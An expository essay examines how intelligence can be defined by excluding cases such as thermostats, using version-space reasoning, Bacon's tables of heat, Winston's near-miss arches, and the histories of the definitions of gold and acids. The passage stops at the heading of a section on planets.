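# Defining intelligence by ruling out what is not intelligent: what the method can and cannot do

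## What it means to define intelligence by ruling things out

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is the ability to learn, reason and deal with new situations. People apply the word to children, crows, chess programs and chatbots, but they disagree about what counts as intelligent. One common way to make the concept more precise is to find something that seems intelligent, judge that it is not, and ask what it lacks. Psychologists have done this with animals, philosophers with imaginary machines, and computer scientists with real machines.

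### The procedure

The method is a loop.

1. Start from accepted cases, meaning systems that everyone in the discussion counts as intelligent. Normally this is an adult human.
2. Propose a criterion that the accepted cases meet.
3. Look for an excluded case, meaning a system that looks intelligent, or meets the criterion, but that people judge not to be intelligent.
4. Say what the excluded case lacks.
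5. Add the missing feature to the criterion, check that the accepted cases still pass, and return to step 3.

The most informative excluded case is a near miss, which differs from an accepted case in only one relevant feature, so there is little doubt about which feature led to the exclusion. Most excluded cases differ in many features. A thermostat, for example, differs from an adult human in almost every way.

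The criterion "acts so as to reach a goal" fits a human, but it also fits a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off to bring a room to a target temperature. Hardly anyone wants to call a thermostat intelligent, so the criterion is too broad, and someone has to say what is missing. Two papers on a related question, what makes something an agent, give different answers. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the thermostat only compares the current temperature with its setpoint and has no way of appraising what a reading matters for. *Discovering Agents* (2022) focuses on adaptation. Humans usually adapt when they learn that their actions now have different consequences, while an existing thermostat keeps switching as before if the heater changes.

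If the second answer is added, the criterion becomes "acts so as to reach a goal, and changes how it acts when its actions stop having their usual effects". The human meets it, the thermostat doesn't, and the search for a case to exclude starts again. But the thermostat's result depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Discovering Agents* points out that designers who knew about the new heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and counts as an agent.

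### Why anyone starts from failures

The method can begin without a theory of intelligence, which matters because no theory is agreed on. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) gathered 70-odd definitions and reported that there was no standard one. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, thought the core of intelligence was judgement, Lewis Terman thought it was abstract thinking, and Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still finds no widely agreed definition.

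People agree more easily about particular cases. The AI researcher Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a definition that does not fit an average human is about something other than intelligence, however good it is otherwise. He also notes that most people do not count an ordinary sorting or arithmetic program as intelligent. Anyone defining intelligence can therefore start with one case to include and one to exclude.

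The philosopher John Searle used the same method to discuss understanding. When critics objected that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, agreed but replied that his argument needed only clear cases at each end. He understands English, for example, and his adding machine understands nothing. He then criticized the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that thermostats can have beliefs. Searle wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that denies this is false. He said he was asserting this without argument.

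McCarthy did not accept the fixed point. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he answered that it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to a system when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and that this is sometimes true of thermostats. He compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set, but a theory of numbers would be worse if it left out the trivial cases. The dispute was about belief, but anyone who thinks of intelligence as a matter of degree can similarly give the thermostat a tiny amount instead of excluding it.

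Thermostats attract this dispute because they are close to the line, on at least one way of drawing it. *Agents and Devices* (2018) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that a thermostat is the simplest artifact one can sensibly describe in terms of what it is trying to do. "If it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of a thermostat, whereas physics describes a falling stone much more simply than a goal does. Agreement about what to exclude tends to be firmest for cases further from the line, such as the sorting program, but it is least useful there because few theories of intelligence depend on those cases.

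Even firm agreement about what a concept covers can later be revised. In an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which Chen retells, "fish" once covered roughly everything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals, until zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded the mammals. Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, and he held that an explication is more or less satisfactory, never simply right or wrong. He wanted the new concept to resemble the old one, and also to be exact, fruitful for science and simple. If he is right, the judgement that thermostats are not intelligent counts in favour of a definition that excludes them, because that definition stays closer to the old concept, but a sufficiently fruitful theory could outweigh this judgement. Searle treats the same kind of judgement as enough to reject any definition that conflicts with it.

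### Starting from a definition instead

The alternative is to write down what intelligence is and apply the result to whatever comes along. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took ten expert definitions and looked for what they share. They found an individual interacting with its surroundings, some goal at which it can succeed or fail, and a stress on learning, which implies that the surroundings hold things it could not have anticipated. Together these make intelligence "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

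$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The weight halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments heavily because they regard preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence as part of intelligence.

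The formula has no cut-off. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score, because chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter place a crude learning program above it. This program keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that has brought the best rewards. It would be a natural next case to exclude in the thermostat loop. It adapts, but it cannot discover that alternating between two actions brings more reward, because it ignores what it did last. Legg and Hutter don't need to exclude it; they give a higher score to a version that remembers further back, and a still higher one to a version that looks two rewards ahead.

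A positive definition also involves arbitrary choices. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) names two problems with this one. First, program length depends on the universal computer used to measure it, and nothing in the concept of intelligence determines which computer to use. Second, an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few environments that take 100 bits or less to describe, although almost all environments take more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because K is uncomputable.

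Legg and Hutter also rely on excluded cases more than their order of presentation suggests. One psychologist in their survey defined intelligence in 1921 as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed, and they ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They remark that if animal intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might rank highest. They also doubt IQ tests for machines, because a set of special-purpose programs for number sequences and verbal analogies could get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else. These cases serve the same purpose as the thermostat above, except that here they rule out rival definitions, and the favoured definition comes from elsewhere.

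McCarthy's *Defining intelligence* (1983) calls trying to define intelligence "not very fruitful" for AI, though it goes on to attempt a sort of definition. He thought AI should identify separate mechanisms, such as tree search, pattern matching and logical inference, and study each by itself.

### An argument from what intelligence is not

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, put the exclusions first. Before they define anything they go through five properties that people confuse with intelligence, and argue that systems can have such properties without it:

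- Sensation, which they treat as a trigger for action. A battery monitor that sends a robot to its charger does the work of hunger.
- Autonomy, or acting without outside supervision, which many unintelligent machines manage.
- Agency, or having a goal and making decisions towards it. A simple control system has this, which is the thermostat case again.
- Skill. For a small enough task, a table of stored answers gives the best response every time.
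- Sentience, by which they mean only that a system's model of the world includes the system. A robot that tracks its own position has some.

They then propose that intelligence consists of at least learning, knowledge and reasoning. Their formula combines six quantities: how well the system's internal model matches the world, how close its chosen actions bring the world to its goal, how fast it chooses them, and how much each of these improves with experience. They admit that they do not know how to measure these quantities.

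Sritriratanarak and Garcia's exclusions don't fully support their conclusion that agency and intelligence are "orthogonal", or independent of each other. A control system with a goal and no intelligence shows that a goal is not enough for intelligence, but to show independence they would also need an example of intelligence without a goal. Their own formula makes such an example difficult to give, because its planning term measures distance from a goal and has nothing to measure without one. It is also hard to see how they would exclude Legg and Hutter's library, since they count any system with at least one of the three components as partially intelligent and define knowledge as information about the world. Perhaps they would answer that a library contains only text, not a working model of anything, but they would then be revising the definition again to exclude another case.

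### Performance, process and kinds

Sritriratanarak and Garcia insist that a test of intelligence should look only at what goes into a system and what comes out. Engineers call this black-box testing, as opposed to white-box testing, where the tester can see the workings. Such a test uses a performance criterion, which considers only what the system does. A driving examiner, for example, judges only whether the candidate handles the car properly. A process criterion also considers how the system does it, like a maths teacher who asks to see the working and gives no marks for a right answer copied from a neighbour.

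Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", meaning that they judge a system by what it does. Searle judges it by how it produces its behaviour. The principle of exclusion, a rule used by animal psychologists, also depends on how behaviour is produced, since it counts behaviour as intelligent only if instinct and simple conditioning cannot explain it. The thermostat can be ruled out on either ground. Anyone can test whether it adapts by swapping the heater and watching what happens, while the objection that it merely compares two temperatures concerns its internal process.

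Both sorts of criterion raise the question of what kind of grouping a good definition would describe. A natural kind is a grouping whose members share an underlying nature or cause, so that knowing one supports predictions about the others. Copper is a standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that all copper has the same atomic structure, which accounts for its conducting electricity, so a person who has tested one piece can predict how the next will behave. "Footwear under $100" reflects a buyer's budget and supports no such predictions. Knives and predators are harder to place because each group is defined by what its members do, and those members may share no underlying nature. Philosophers disagree about whether such functional groupings are natural kinds. Intelligence could turn out to resemble any of these examples.

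### Two claims about where the loop leads

On the optimistic view, each time we rule out something that only seems intelligent, the definition gets closer to a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how we define it. If so, people who start by ruling out different cases should end up with similar criteria, and a criterion based on old cases should still hold for new systems.

The rival claim is that the criterion depends only on which cases people consider. If talking parrots had been as common as thermostats, the first clause anyone added might have required a thing to mean what it says, not to adapt. This is called boundary drift, a change in what a concept covers that comes from the cases considered and not from anything learned about the thing it describes.

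In the introduction to *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter note that people once took memory and arithmetic for hallmarks of human intelligence, but that these tasks no longer seem to test a machine's intelligence at all. This is an instance of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Legg and Hutter expect the concept of intelligence to keep evolving with technology, yet they ask for a definition built on principles unlikely to change over time.

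Sritriratanarak and Garcia face the same problem with the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. They reject the test, and deny that rejecting it after chatbots began to do well is moving the goalposts. They argue that Turing was wrong from the start to assume that great skill at conversation implied intelligence, and that the chatbots' success only revealed the mistake. They may be right, but this argument doesn't show that they haven't moved the goalposts, because someone who had would make it too.

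The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos distinguished such cases by calling a revision progressive if it yields new predictions that could fail, and degenerating if it only protects a verdict. In the thermostat example, the clause about adapting is progressive if it leads to a further testable prediction, such as that systems which pass it will also learn unfamiliar tasks faster than systems which don't. If the clause only excludes thermostats, it is degenerating.

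## What an excluded case can teach: the logic, with a worked example

A thermostat acts towards a goal but is not intelligent, so acting towards a goal is not sufficient for intelligence. One counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency. The thermostat does not show that a goal is unnecessary, because intelligence might require a goal along with other things.

Excluding the thermostat also doesn't show which of its shortcomings matters. It can't learn, has no language and contains no living cells, and anyone who picks one of these as the missing feature based on this case alone is guessing.

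A full definition claims that certain features are both necessary and sufficient, and a counterexample can disprove either claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its account of the method of cases. The best-known counterexamples concern knowledge, which many philosophers once defined as justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes, correctly and with good reason, that it is three o'clock. Most philosophers judge that she does not know the time. Such cases are named after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. They count only against the claim that justified true belief is sufficient for knowledge, and give no reason to think that people can know things that are false. Philosophers still disagree about what to add to the definition.

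### Bacon's tables for heat

In *The New Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure for studying nature. His example was heat. He wanted to find its "form", meaning the law that governs heat in every substance, and he began with three tables.

The first table lists things that are hot, however different otherwise: sunlight, flames, boiling liquids, rubbed wood, quicklime sprinkled with water, fresh horse dung. Bacon limited the second to things that resemble these but are not hot, because a list of everything that isn't hot would never end. He paired sunlight with moonlight, and red-hot bodies with rotten wood and glow-worms, which shine but are not hot to the touch. The third table covers degrees of heat, such as how an animal's heat rises with exercise or fever.

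Bacon next rejected any property that is missing from something hot, present in something that isn't hot, or greater where the heat is less. Light fails in all three ways. Boiling water is hot but gives no light, moonlight gives light but no heat, and red-hot iron is hotter than burning alcohol but less bright. Boiling water shows that light is not necessary for heat, and moonlight shows that it is not sufficient. If moonlight had been his only example, Bacon could not have ruled out that heat is light plus something else.

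In the older translation on Project Gutenberg, Bacon writes that God, and perhaps angels, can recognize forms directly, while humans must "proceed first by negatives, and then ... conclude with affirmatives". He expected the true form to remain after a correct exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon* notes that his method is often called eliminative induction.

Bacon guessed that heat is a kind of motion before he had finished the exclusion. He called this early guess the first vintage, and he allowed it because he thought truth emerges more easily from error than from confusion. But his own tables included wind and the air from bellows, which move and yet cool things. By the rule he had used on light, he should have excluded motion too. Instead he kept it and added the condition that the motion must be in a body's small particles, not in the body as a whole. This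 is the same step as adding "and adapts" after the thermostat, and here it worked out well, because physicists now explain heat by the random motion of molecules.

Other parts of the guess were wrong. Bacon also held that the motion of heat tends upwards, because a poker in the fire burns a hand above it sooner than a hand below it. Rising hot air explains this, but nothing in his tables of absent heat counted against an upward tendency, so he kept it in the definition. He also wrongly listed as hot some things that share little more than a sensation with hot things, such as herbs that burn the tongue, vinegar on broken skin and even bitter cold. If he had rejected a property because vinegar lacked it, he might have ruled out the correct one.

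### Aristotle on defining by what is missing

Bacon expected something positive to remain after the exclusions. Aristotle had already argued that a lack cannot define a kind. In *On the Parts of Animals*, he criticizes writers who defined each species by repeatedly dividing animals in two. Whenever they split a group into, say, feathered and featherless, the animals in one half were grouped only by what they lacked. "Feathered" can be divided further, because feathers can be barbed or unbarbed, but "featherless" can't, because there are no kinds of not having feathers.

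The objection doesn't undermine "not intelligent" as a label for thermostats, trees and libraries, since nobody needs a theory of what those have in common. It matters more when intelligence itself is defined negatively, as in the principle of exclusion from animal psychology. Behaviour that instinct and simple conditioning can't explain might come from one ability, or from several that are as different as a snake and an earthworm, which both lack feet.

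Aristotle has another complaint, which applies to the whole process of adding clauses to a definition. Suppose someone divides animals into feathered and featherless, and then divides the feathered ones into wild and tame. Tameness is not a way of being feathered, so the resulting definition, he writes, is unified only in the way that sentences joined by conjunctions are. "Acts towards a goal, and is alive" has this fault, because being alive is not a way of acting towards a goal. "Acts towards a goal, and adapts when its actions stop working" perhaps avoids it, because adapting is a way of pursuing a goal.

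His remedy was to start with groups that people already recognize, such as birds and fishes, and to define each by many features at once. He adds that the absence of a feature then becomes usable. It tells us little on its own, but it can help pick out a group that other features have already narrowed down.

### Eight definitions of intelligence

A small example makes it possible to count what each exclusion achieves. Suppose that only three features could matter to intelligence, and that a system either has each one or lacks it:

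- F: it is flexible across tasks.
- L: it learns.
- M: it has an internal model of its surroundings.

Suppose also that a definition is a list of required features. For example, {F, L} requires a system to be flexible and to learn, and a system that also has a model still meets it. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible definitions, from {F, L, M} down to the empty list, under which everything is intelligent.

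An adult human has all three features and therefore meets all eight definitions, so accepting the human as intelligent removes none of them. The thermostat, we assume, has none of the features, so it meets only the empty list, the definition that requires no features. Excluding the thermostat removes that definition and leaves seven.

Suppose we next exclude a game program that learns and has a model of its game but can do nothing else. It has L and M but not F, so it meets four definitions: the empty list, {L}, {M} and {L, M}. Excluding it removes all four, though excluding the thermostat had already removed the empty list. The remaining definitions are {F}, {F, L}, {F, M} and {F, L, M}. All of them require flexibility, so the exclusions have settled that intelligence requires flexibility, but not whether it also requires learning or a model.

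This is the reasoning behind candidate elimination, an algorithm that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell devised in the 1970s. It tracks every definition that agrees with all the verdicts so far, a set Mitchell called the version space. To save memory, it stores only the least and most demanding of these definitions, since every definition between them also agrees with the verdicts. In the example, the most demanding definition is {F, L, M} throughout. The least demanding is the empty list at first. Ruling out the thermostat replaces it with three definitions, {F}, {L} and {M}, and ruling out the game program leaves only {F}.

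Suppose a system is flexible and has a model but does not learn. {F} and {F, M} count it as intelligent, while {F, L} and {F, L, M} do not. If people accept it, learning is unnecessary and the first two definitions remain. If they exclude it, learning is required and the other two remain. Choosing between those two would take another verdict, on a system that is flexible and learns but has no model. The earlier verdicts don't settle whether the non-learning system is intelligent, so whether the definition requires learning depends on how people judge this one system. Someone who already thinks learning is essential will exclude it and so arrive at a definition that requires learning.

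Exclusions can only make the definition more demanding. No number of them would rule out {F, L, M}, because a system that meets it has everything the human has. Only an accepted case that lacks a feature can show that the feature is unnecessary. If adult humans are the only accepted cases, none of them lacks a human feature, so no human feature can be removed from the list.

The algorithm also never revises a verdict. If the game program was intelligent and the right definition was {L}, then the mistaken verdict removed that definition permanently. Brian Weatherson (2003) argues in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that such mistakes are a real possibility even for Gettier's cases. He points out that intuitions about cases are often unreliable, and he suspects them most when respecting them would mean replacing a simple, largely successful theory with a complicated one full of special provisions.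 On his view, philosophers should perhaps have kept the definition of knowledge and explained why the cases seem to refute it.

Sometimes no candidate definition fits all the verdicts. Suppose people exclude the thermostat but accept one system that is only flexible and another that only learns. The first acceptance rules out requiring L or M, and the second rules out requiring F or M. That leaves only the empty list, which is ruled out because it would admit the thermostat. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, warns that a version space can easily become empty. When that happens, either a verdict was wrong or the concept is not a list of required features. For example, "flexible or learns" would fit all the verdicts. Weatherson distrusts definitions of this kind and would recheck the verdicts first, whereas someone who trusts the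 verdicts would accept the "or".

### Near misses

Excluding the game program ruled out four definitions, and excluding the thermostat ruled out only one, because the game program lacks only one feature. Excluding a system shows that at least one of the features it lacks is required. If it lacks only flexibility, then flexibility is required. If it lacks both flexibility and learning, the exclusion rules out two definitions but doesn't show which of the two features is required.

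Adding more distant cases doesn't solve this. Suppose people exclude three systems, each with a different one of the three features. Intelligence must then require at least two features, but four definitions still fit, and no single feature appears in all of them. An accepted case can help show which missing feature led to an exclusion. If people exclude a system that lacks only flexibility and learning, but accept one that lacks only learning, they must have excluded the first because it lacks flexibility.

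Around 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston wrote a program that used near misses to learn concepts from a few examples. In *Lecture 15* of his MIT course on artificial intelligence, he explained the method by imagining a Martian who has never seen an arch. A teacher shows the Martian two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The Martian gets a rough idea of an arch but can't tell which of its features matter.

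The teacher then shows the blocks with the uprights no longer supporting the top one, and says that this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds one kind of difference, and changes "supports" to "must support". Next the teacher pushes the uprights together under the top block and says that this isn't an arch either. The only new fact is that the uprights touch, so the program adds "must not touch". That clause states something an arch lacks, and it is useful for the reason Aristotle gave: the other clauses have already narrowed the candidates to three blocks arranged in a certain way.

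Winston observed that accepted examples always widen the definition, whereas near misses always narrow it. When the teacher paints the top block red and still calls the thing an arch, the program allows the top to be white or red. If the teacher then accepts a blue top, and those are the only three colours in the program's world, it ignores colour. When the teacher accepts a wedge in place of the top brick, the program allows a brick or a wedge, but not just any object.

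The program works from a description of the blocks that records which block supports which and which blocks touch. The description leaves out height and material because Winston didn't think they mattered. The program also treats the loss of two supports as one kind of difference. So whether a case is a near miss depends on how someone chose to describe it. The Martian also has a teacher who already knows what an arch is and picks the cases accordingly, but nobody is in that position with intelligence.

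### Adding a feature that was left off the list

The game program counts as a near miss only because the list of features is short. If we add a fourth feature, B, for being made of living tissue, there are 16 possible definitions, and the human meets every one because it has all four features. The game program lacks both F and B, so it is no longer a near miss.

Excluding the thermostat and the game program still removes four definitions, which leaves 12. Each of the 12 requires flexibility, living tissue or both. One of them is {B} alone, the definition "is alive". It is a bad definition of intelligence, but excluding more machines would never remove it, because no machine in the example is alive. It would fit every verdict, just as "tends upwards" fitted Bacon's tables.

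This changes when they exclude their first living thing. If a tree has B and none of the other features, excluding it removes {B} and leaves 11 definitions, including {B, L}, {B, M} and {B, L, M}. To remove those three, they would have to exclude a living counterpart of the game program, perhaps an animal that learns and has an internal model but can apply them to only one task. If they do, the eight remaining definitions all require flexibility, which excluding the game program alone seemed to establish when there were three features.

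Half of those eight also require living tissue. A machine that is flexible, learns and has an internal model would be the near miss that settles the matter. But deciding whether to accept such a machine means deciding whether a machine can be intelligent. People who hoped to answer that question with a definition would have to answer it before they had the definition.

Bacon saw part of this problem. He admitted that his table of exclusions could not be correct without sound notions of the simple properties it rejects, and that some of his notions, such as "celestial nature" and "rarity", were vague. A missing property causes the same trouble as a vague one, because excluding cases can only remove candidates that someone has already thought of.

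### Dropping the restriction to required features

Every definition so far has been a list of requirements, but concepts can take other forms. A concept could be "flexible or learns", "has exactly two of the three features", or an arbitrary selection of feature combinations.

A system can have any combination of F, L and M, which gives eight possible descriptions. An unrestricted concept can include or exclude each description independently, so there are 2⁸ = 256 concepts. The verdicts on the human, the thermostat and the game program settle three of the descriptions. The other five can still be included or excluded, so 2⁵ = 32 concepts remain. The table compares these 32 concepts with the four definitions that are consistent with the same three verdicts under the restriction.

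| What the system has | Surviving definitions that accept it (of 4) | Surviving concepts that accept it (of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 1 | 16 |
| L only | 0 | 16 |
| M only | 0 | 16 |
| F and L | 2 | 16 |
| F and M | 2 | 16 |

Under the restriction, three verdicts settled two cases that nobody had considered. A system that only learns, or only has a model, is not intelligent, because every surviving definition requires flexibility. Without the restriction, the verdicts settle only the cases that were judged. For each remaining concept that accepts a system with F and M, there is another that fits the same three verdicts and differs only in rejecting that system. The same is true of each unjudged description, so the remaining concepts always split 16 to 16. Even after seven of the eight descriptions have been judged, two concepts remain, and they differ on the eighth.

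So exclusion generalizes only if we first assume which definitions are eligible. Machine learning researchers call such an assumption a bias, without implying unfairness. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* explains that some people call candidate elimination unbiased because it adds no preference of its own once the set of definitions is fixed. The bias lies in fixing the set, and requiring definitions to be lists of conditions that must all hold is enough to allow predictions.

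An assumption can also rank the definitions instead of ruling some out. The textbook's example is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict. A tree can represent any of the 256 concepts, but the usual learning programs prefer small trees. With F, L and M, the smallest tree that fits the three verdicts has one question, whether the system is flexible. It accepts the system with F and M, the case that split the four definitions evenly, and that answer comes entirely from the preference for small trees. If living tissue is added to the features, a tree with the single question "is it alive?" is just as small and fits the same verdicts, so the program's choice between the two can depend on the order in which it searches.

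The assumption that definitions are lists of requirements at least makes a prediction that could fail, as Lakatos asked of a progressive revision. After the first three verdicts, it implies that people will also exclude a system that only learns. If they accept such a system, no eligible definition is left, and they must give up the assumption or change a verdict. But the prediction is about what people will call intelligent, so it would not show whether a system that passes can do anything else that the human can.

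## How gold, acids, planets and life were delimited

A lump of metal that passes several tests for gold will almost always pass the next one too, so the tests predict its other properties as well as whether people will call it gold. Chemists eventually found out why these properties occur together. Gold is therefore the best example for anyone who hopes that ruling out false cases leads to a natural kind, while acids, planets and life have messier histories.

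### Gold

Pyrite, a compound of iron and sulphur, has a yellow shine that has fooled many prospectors. The philosopher Edward Feser compares artificial intelligence to it. Simple tests distinguish pyrite from gold. Gold is about 19 times as dense as water, and pyrite only about five times. A hammer flattens gold but shatters pyrite. For a more exact test, an assayer melts the sample with lead and heats the result in a dish of bone ash. The lead and other base metals turn into oxides, which soak into the dish and leave a bead of gold and silver. Nitric acid then dissolves the silver, leaving the gold.

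Refiners relied on such tests for centuries without knowing why they worked, and a careless or hopeful assayer could still get the wrong answer. In 1576 the explorer Martin Frobisher brought a black stone from Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, to London. Several assayers found no gold in it, but one, Giovanni Battista Agnello, reported some. Investors believed Agnello, and Frobisher's ships carried home more than 1,000 tons of rock before the investors accepted that it was worthless.

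Pyrite differs from gold in so many ways that excluding it shows little about what gold is. Platinum and tungsten resemble gold more closely. Platinum is denser than gold and also resists nitric acid, so eighteenth-century forgers mixed it into gold. Tungsten has almost the same density as gold, and modern forgers hide it inside gold bars. A definition of gold as the metal 19 times as dense as water would include tungsten. But other tests can distinguish the two, because tungsten is much harder and melts at a far higher temperature.

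In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke distinguished two meanings of the essence of gold. The nominal essence is the list of observable features by which a speaker recognizes gold, such as being yellow, heavy and malleable. The real essence is the hidden arrangement of particles that produces those features. Locke held that people sort things by nominal essences because they don't know the real ones, and that the lists differ from person to person. A child who has noticed only gold's shining yellow colour may call the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. On this view, speakers draw the boundary of gold themselves. Locke thought it an abuse of language to make "gold" stand for a hidden essence that nobody could describe.

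Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, that people use the word "gold" in just the way Locke objected to. He imagined discovering that gold is really blue and only looks yellow because of an optical illusion in the air around gold mines. People would conclude that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. So being yellow is not part of what "gold" means, although it helps people recognize the metal. Pyrite suggests that, conversely, a substance could have every feature on somebody's list and still not be gold.

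The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar view in the 1970s. He argued that speakers attach the word "gold" to samples, and that it then applies to anything with the same underlying nature, whether or not anyone knows what that nature is. Putnam considers a piece of metal that passes every test available to Archimedes but that a modern chemist can tell is not gold. If Archimedes had called it gold, he would have been wrong, even though nobody alive then could have corrected him. Putnam also pointed out how much speakers rely on experts. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he meant different trees by the two words because other people knew the difference.

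If Locke is right, someone who rules out pyrite as gold is comparing it with a list of features, and can be wrong only about whether it matches. If Kripke and Putnam are right, that person is guessing about a hidden nature, and later evidence can overturn the guess. Cleland (2022) argues in *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’* that Kripke and Putnam's arguments show that nobody can define a natural kind term, though such a term can still be useful in science.

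In the early twentieth century, physicists worked out what makes a substance gold. Every gold atom has 79 protons in its nucleus, and no atom of any other element has that number. The number of protons, called the atomic number, determines how many electrons a neutral atom has, and the arrangement of those electrons explains why gold resists nitric acid and is malleable. Pyrite contains iron, with 26 protons per atom, and sulphur, with 16. In 1913 Henry Moseley showed how to work out an element's atomic number from the X-rays it gives off. His method doesn't depend on colour, weight or hardness, but it distinguishes gold from pyrite, as the refiners' tests did.

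At about the same time, chemists found that lead from uranium ores has lighter atoms than ordinary lead, though the two react alike. Chemists had long identified elements by atomic weight, so they could have counted these as two elements. They counted them as one because the number of protons predicts how an atom reacts, and its weight mostly does not. Both groupings fit the facts about atoms, and chemists chose the one that was more useful to them.

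The samples might also have had no common nature. *Defining 'Life'* (Cleland and Chyba, 2002) gives the example of jade, taken from Putnam. People used the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, before chemical analysis and microscopes showed that they differ, and jewellers still sell both as jade. Putnam's account explains how a word can pick out a hidden nature, but it can't guarantee that the samples share one.

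### Acids

People first recognized acids by their effects, too. Acids taste sour, turn litmus red, make chalk fizz, and lose these properties when mixed with enough alkali. In *Acidity*, Ruthenberg and Chang (2017) emphasize that chemists built up rich practical knowledge of acids fairly independently of any theory of what acids are. Chemists also tried to rank acids by strength, but had no proper measurement scale until pH in 1909.

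In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier burned sulphur and phosphorus and found that each combined with part of the air to form a substance that made an acid in water. Carbon did the same when burned. He concluded that all acids contain this part of the air, and he named it oxygen, from the Greek for "acid-former". Nobody had extracted oxygen from muriatic acid, a common acid now called hydrochloric acid, but Lavoisier assumed that it consisted of oxygen and some element that no one had yet isolated.

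The English chemist Humphry Davy found evidence against both halves of this definition. In 1807 he passed an electric current through caustic potash and caustic soda and obtained two new metals, potassium and sodium, which turned back into alkalis when they combined with oxygen and water. Alkalis therefore contain oxygen too, so a substance can contain oxygen without being an acid. Davy then tried to extract oxygen from chlorine, which most chemists believed to be muriatic acid with extra oxygen, but even white-hot charcoal removed none. In 1810 he concluded that chlorine is an element and that muriatic acid consists of hydrogen and chlorine, which meant that an acid need not contain oxygen.

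Chemists could use muriatic acid, an accepted case, to reject the requirement that acids contain oxygen because they were surer that it was an acid than that the requirement was true. Until about 1820, however, the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius held that chlorine contained oxygen that nobody had managed to extract. Lakatos would call this claim a degenerating revision.

In 1838 the German chemist Justus von Liebig proposed that an acid contains hydrogen that a metal can replace. Zinc, for example, drives the hydrogen out of hydrochloric acid as gas. The qualification matters because methane and sugar also contain hydrogen, and neither is an acid in the ordinary sense. In the 1880s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius suggested that acids release hydrogen ions (hydrogen atoms that have lost their electron) in water, while bases, which include alkalis, release hydroxide ions. The two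 kinds of ion combine into water, which explains why acids and bases neutralize each other.

Ammonia is a base but contains no hydroxide. It also reacts with hydrogen chloride when both are dry gases, forming a white smoke of the same salt they form in water. On Arrhenius's definition, the reaction between the dry gases involves no acid and no base. In 1923 Johannes Brønsted in Denmark and Thomas Lowry in England independently proposed a definition that covers it. Under this definition, an acid gives up a proton (a hydrogen ion) and a base takes one. "Acid" then describes what a substance does in a particular reaction. Water acts as a base when it takes a proton from hydrogen chloride, but as an acid when it gives one to ammonia.

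The American chemist Gilbert Lewis went further in the same year and defined an acid as anything that accepts a pair of electrons from another substance. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, but Lewis counted it as an acid because it combines with ammonia by accepting a pair of electrons. He later found that such substances change the colours of some indicator dyes just as familiar acids do.

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang argues that these definitions do not pick out a single natural kind. Boron trifluoride is an acid under Lewis's definition but not under Brønsted and Lowry's. Hydrogen chloride is a standard acid for Brønsted and Lowry, but on a strict reading of Lewis the acid is only the proton it delivers, because the proton accepts the electrons. The pH scale measures hydrogen ions, so it can't rank Lewis acids, whose order of strength can change depending on the base they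 react with. The everyday notion of an acid, as something sour that turns litmus red, has also remained in use.

In *Hasok Chang on the nature of acids*, Scerri (2022) criticizes Chang's account, which he says treats the Lewis definition as a kind of "rupture" with earlier uses of the term. One reason to resist Chang's view is that Lewis could still explain the older cases, since a base takes a proton by offering it a pair of electrons. The proton-givers could then be one group within a wider kind. But this wider kind also includes metal ions and many other things that nobody had called acids before. Chemists seem to recognize the difference, because they say "Lewis acid" for the wider group and plain "acid" for something that gives up protons. This usage favours Chang's view, at least about how the word works.

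Having two definitions of an acid has caused chemists little trouble, because each helps them make predictions. Knowing which substances give up protons lets them predict which solutions will conduct electricity, and knowing which accept electron pairs lets them predict reactions that involve no hydrogen.

### Planets

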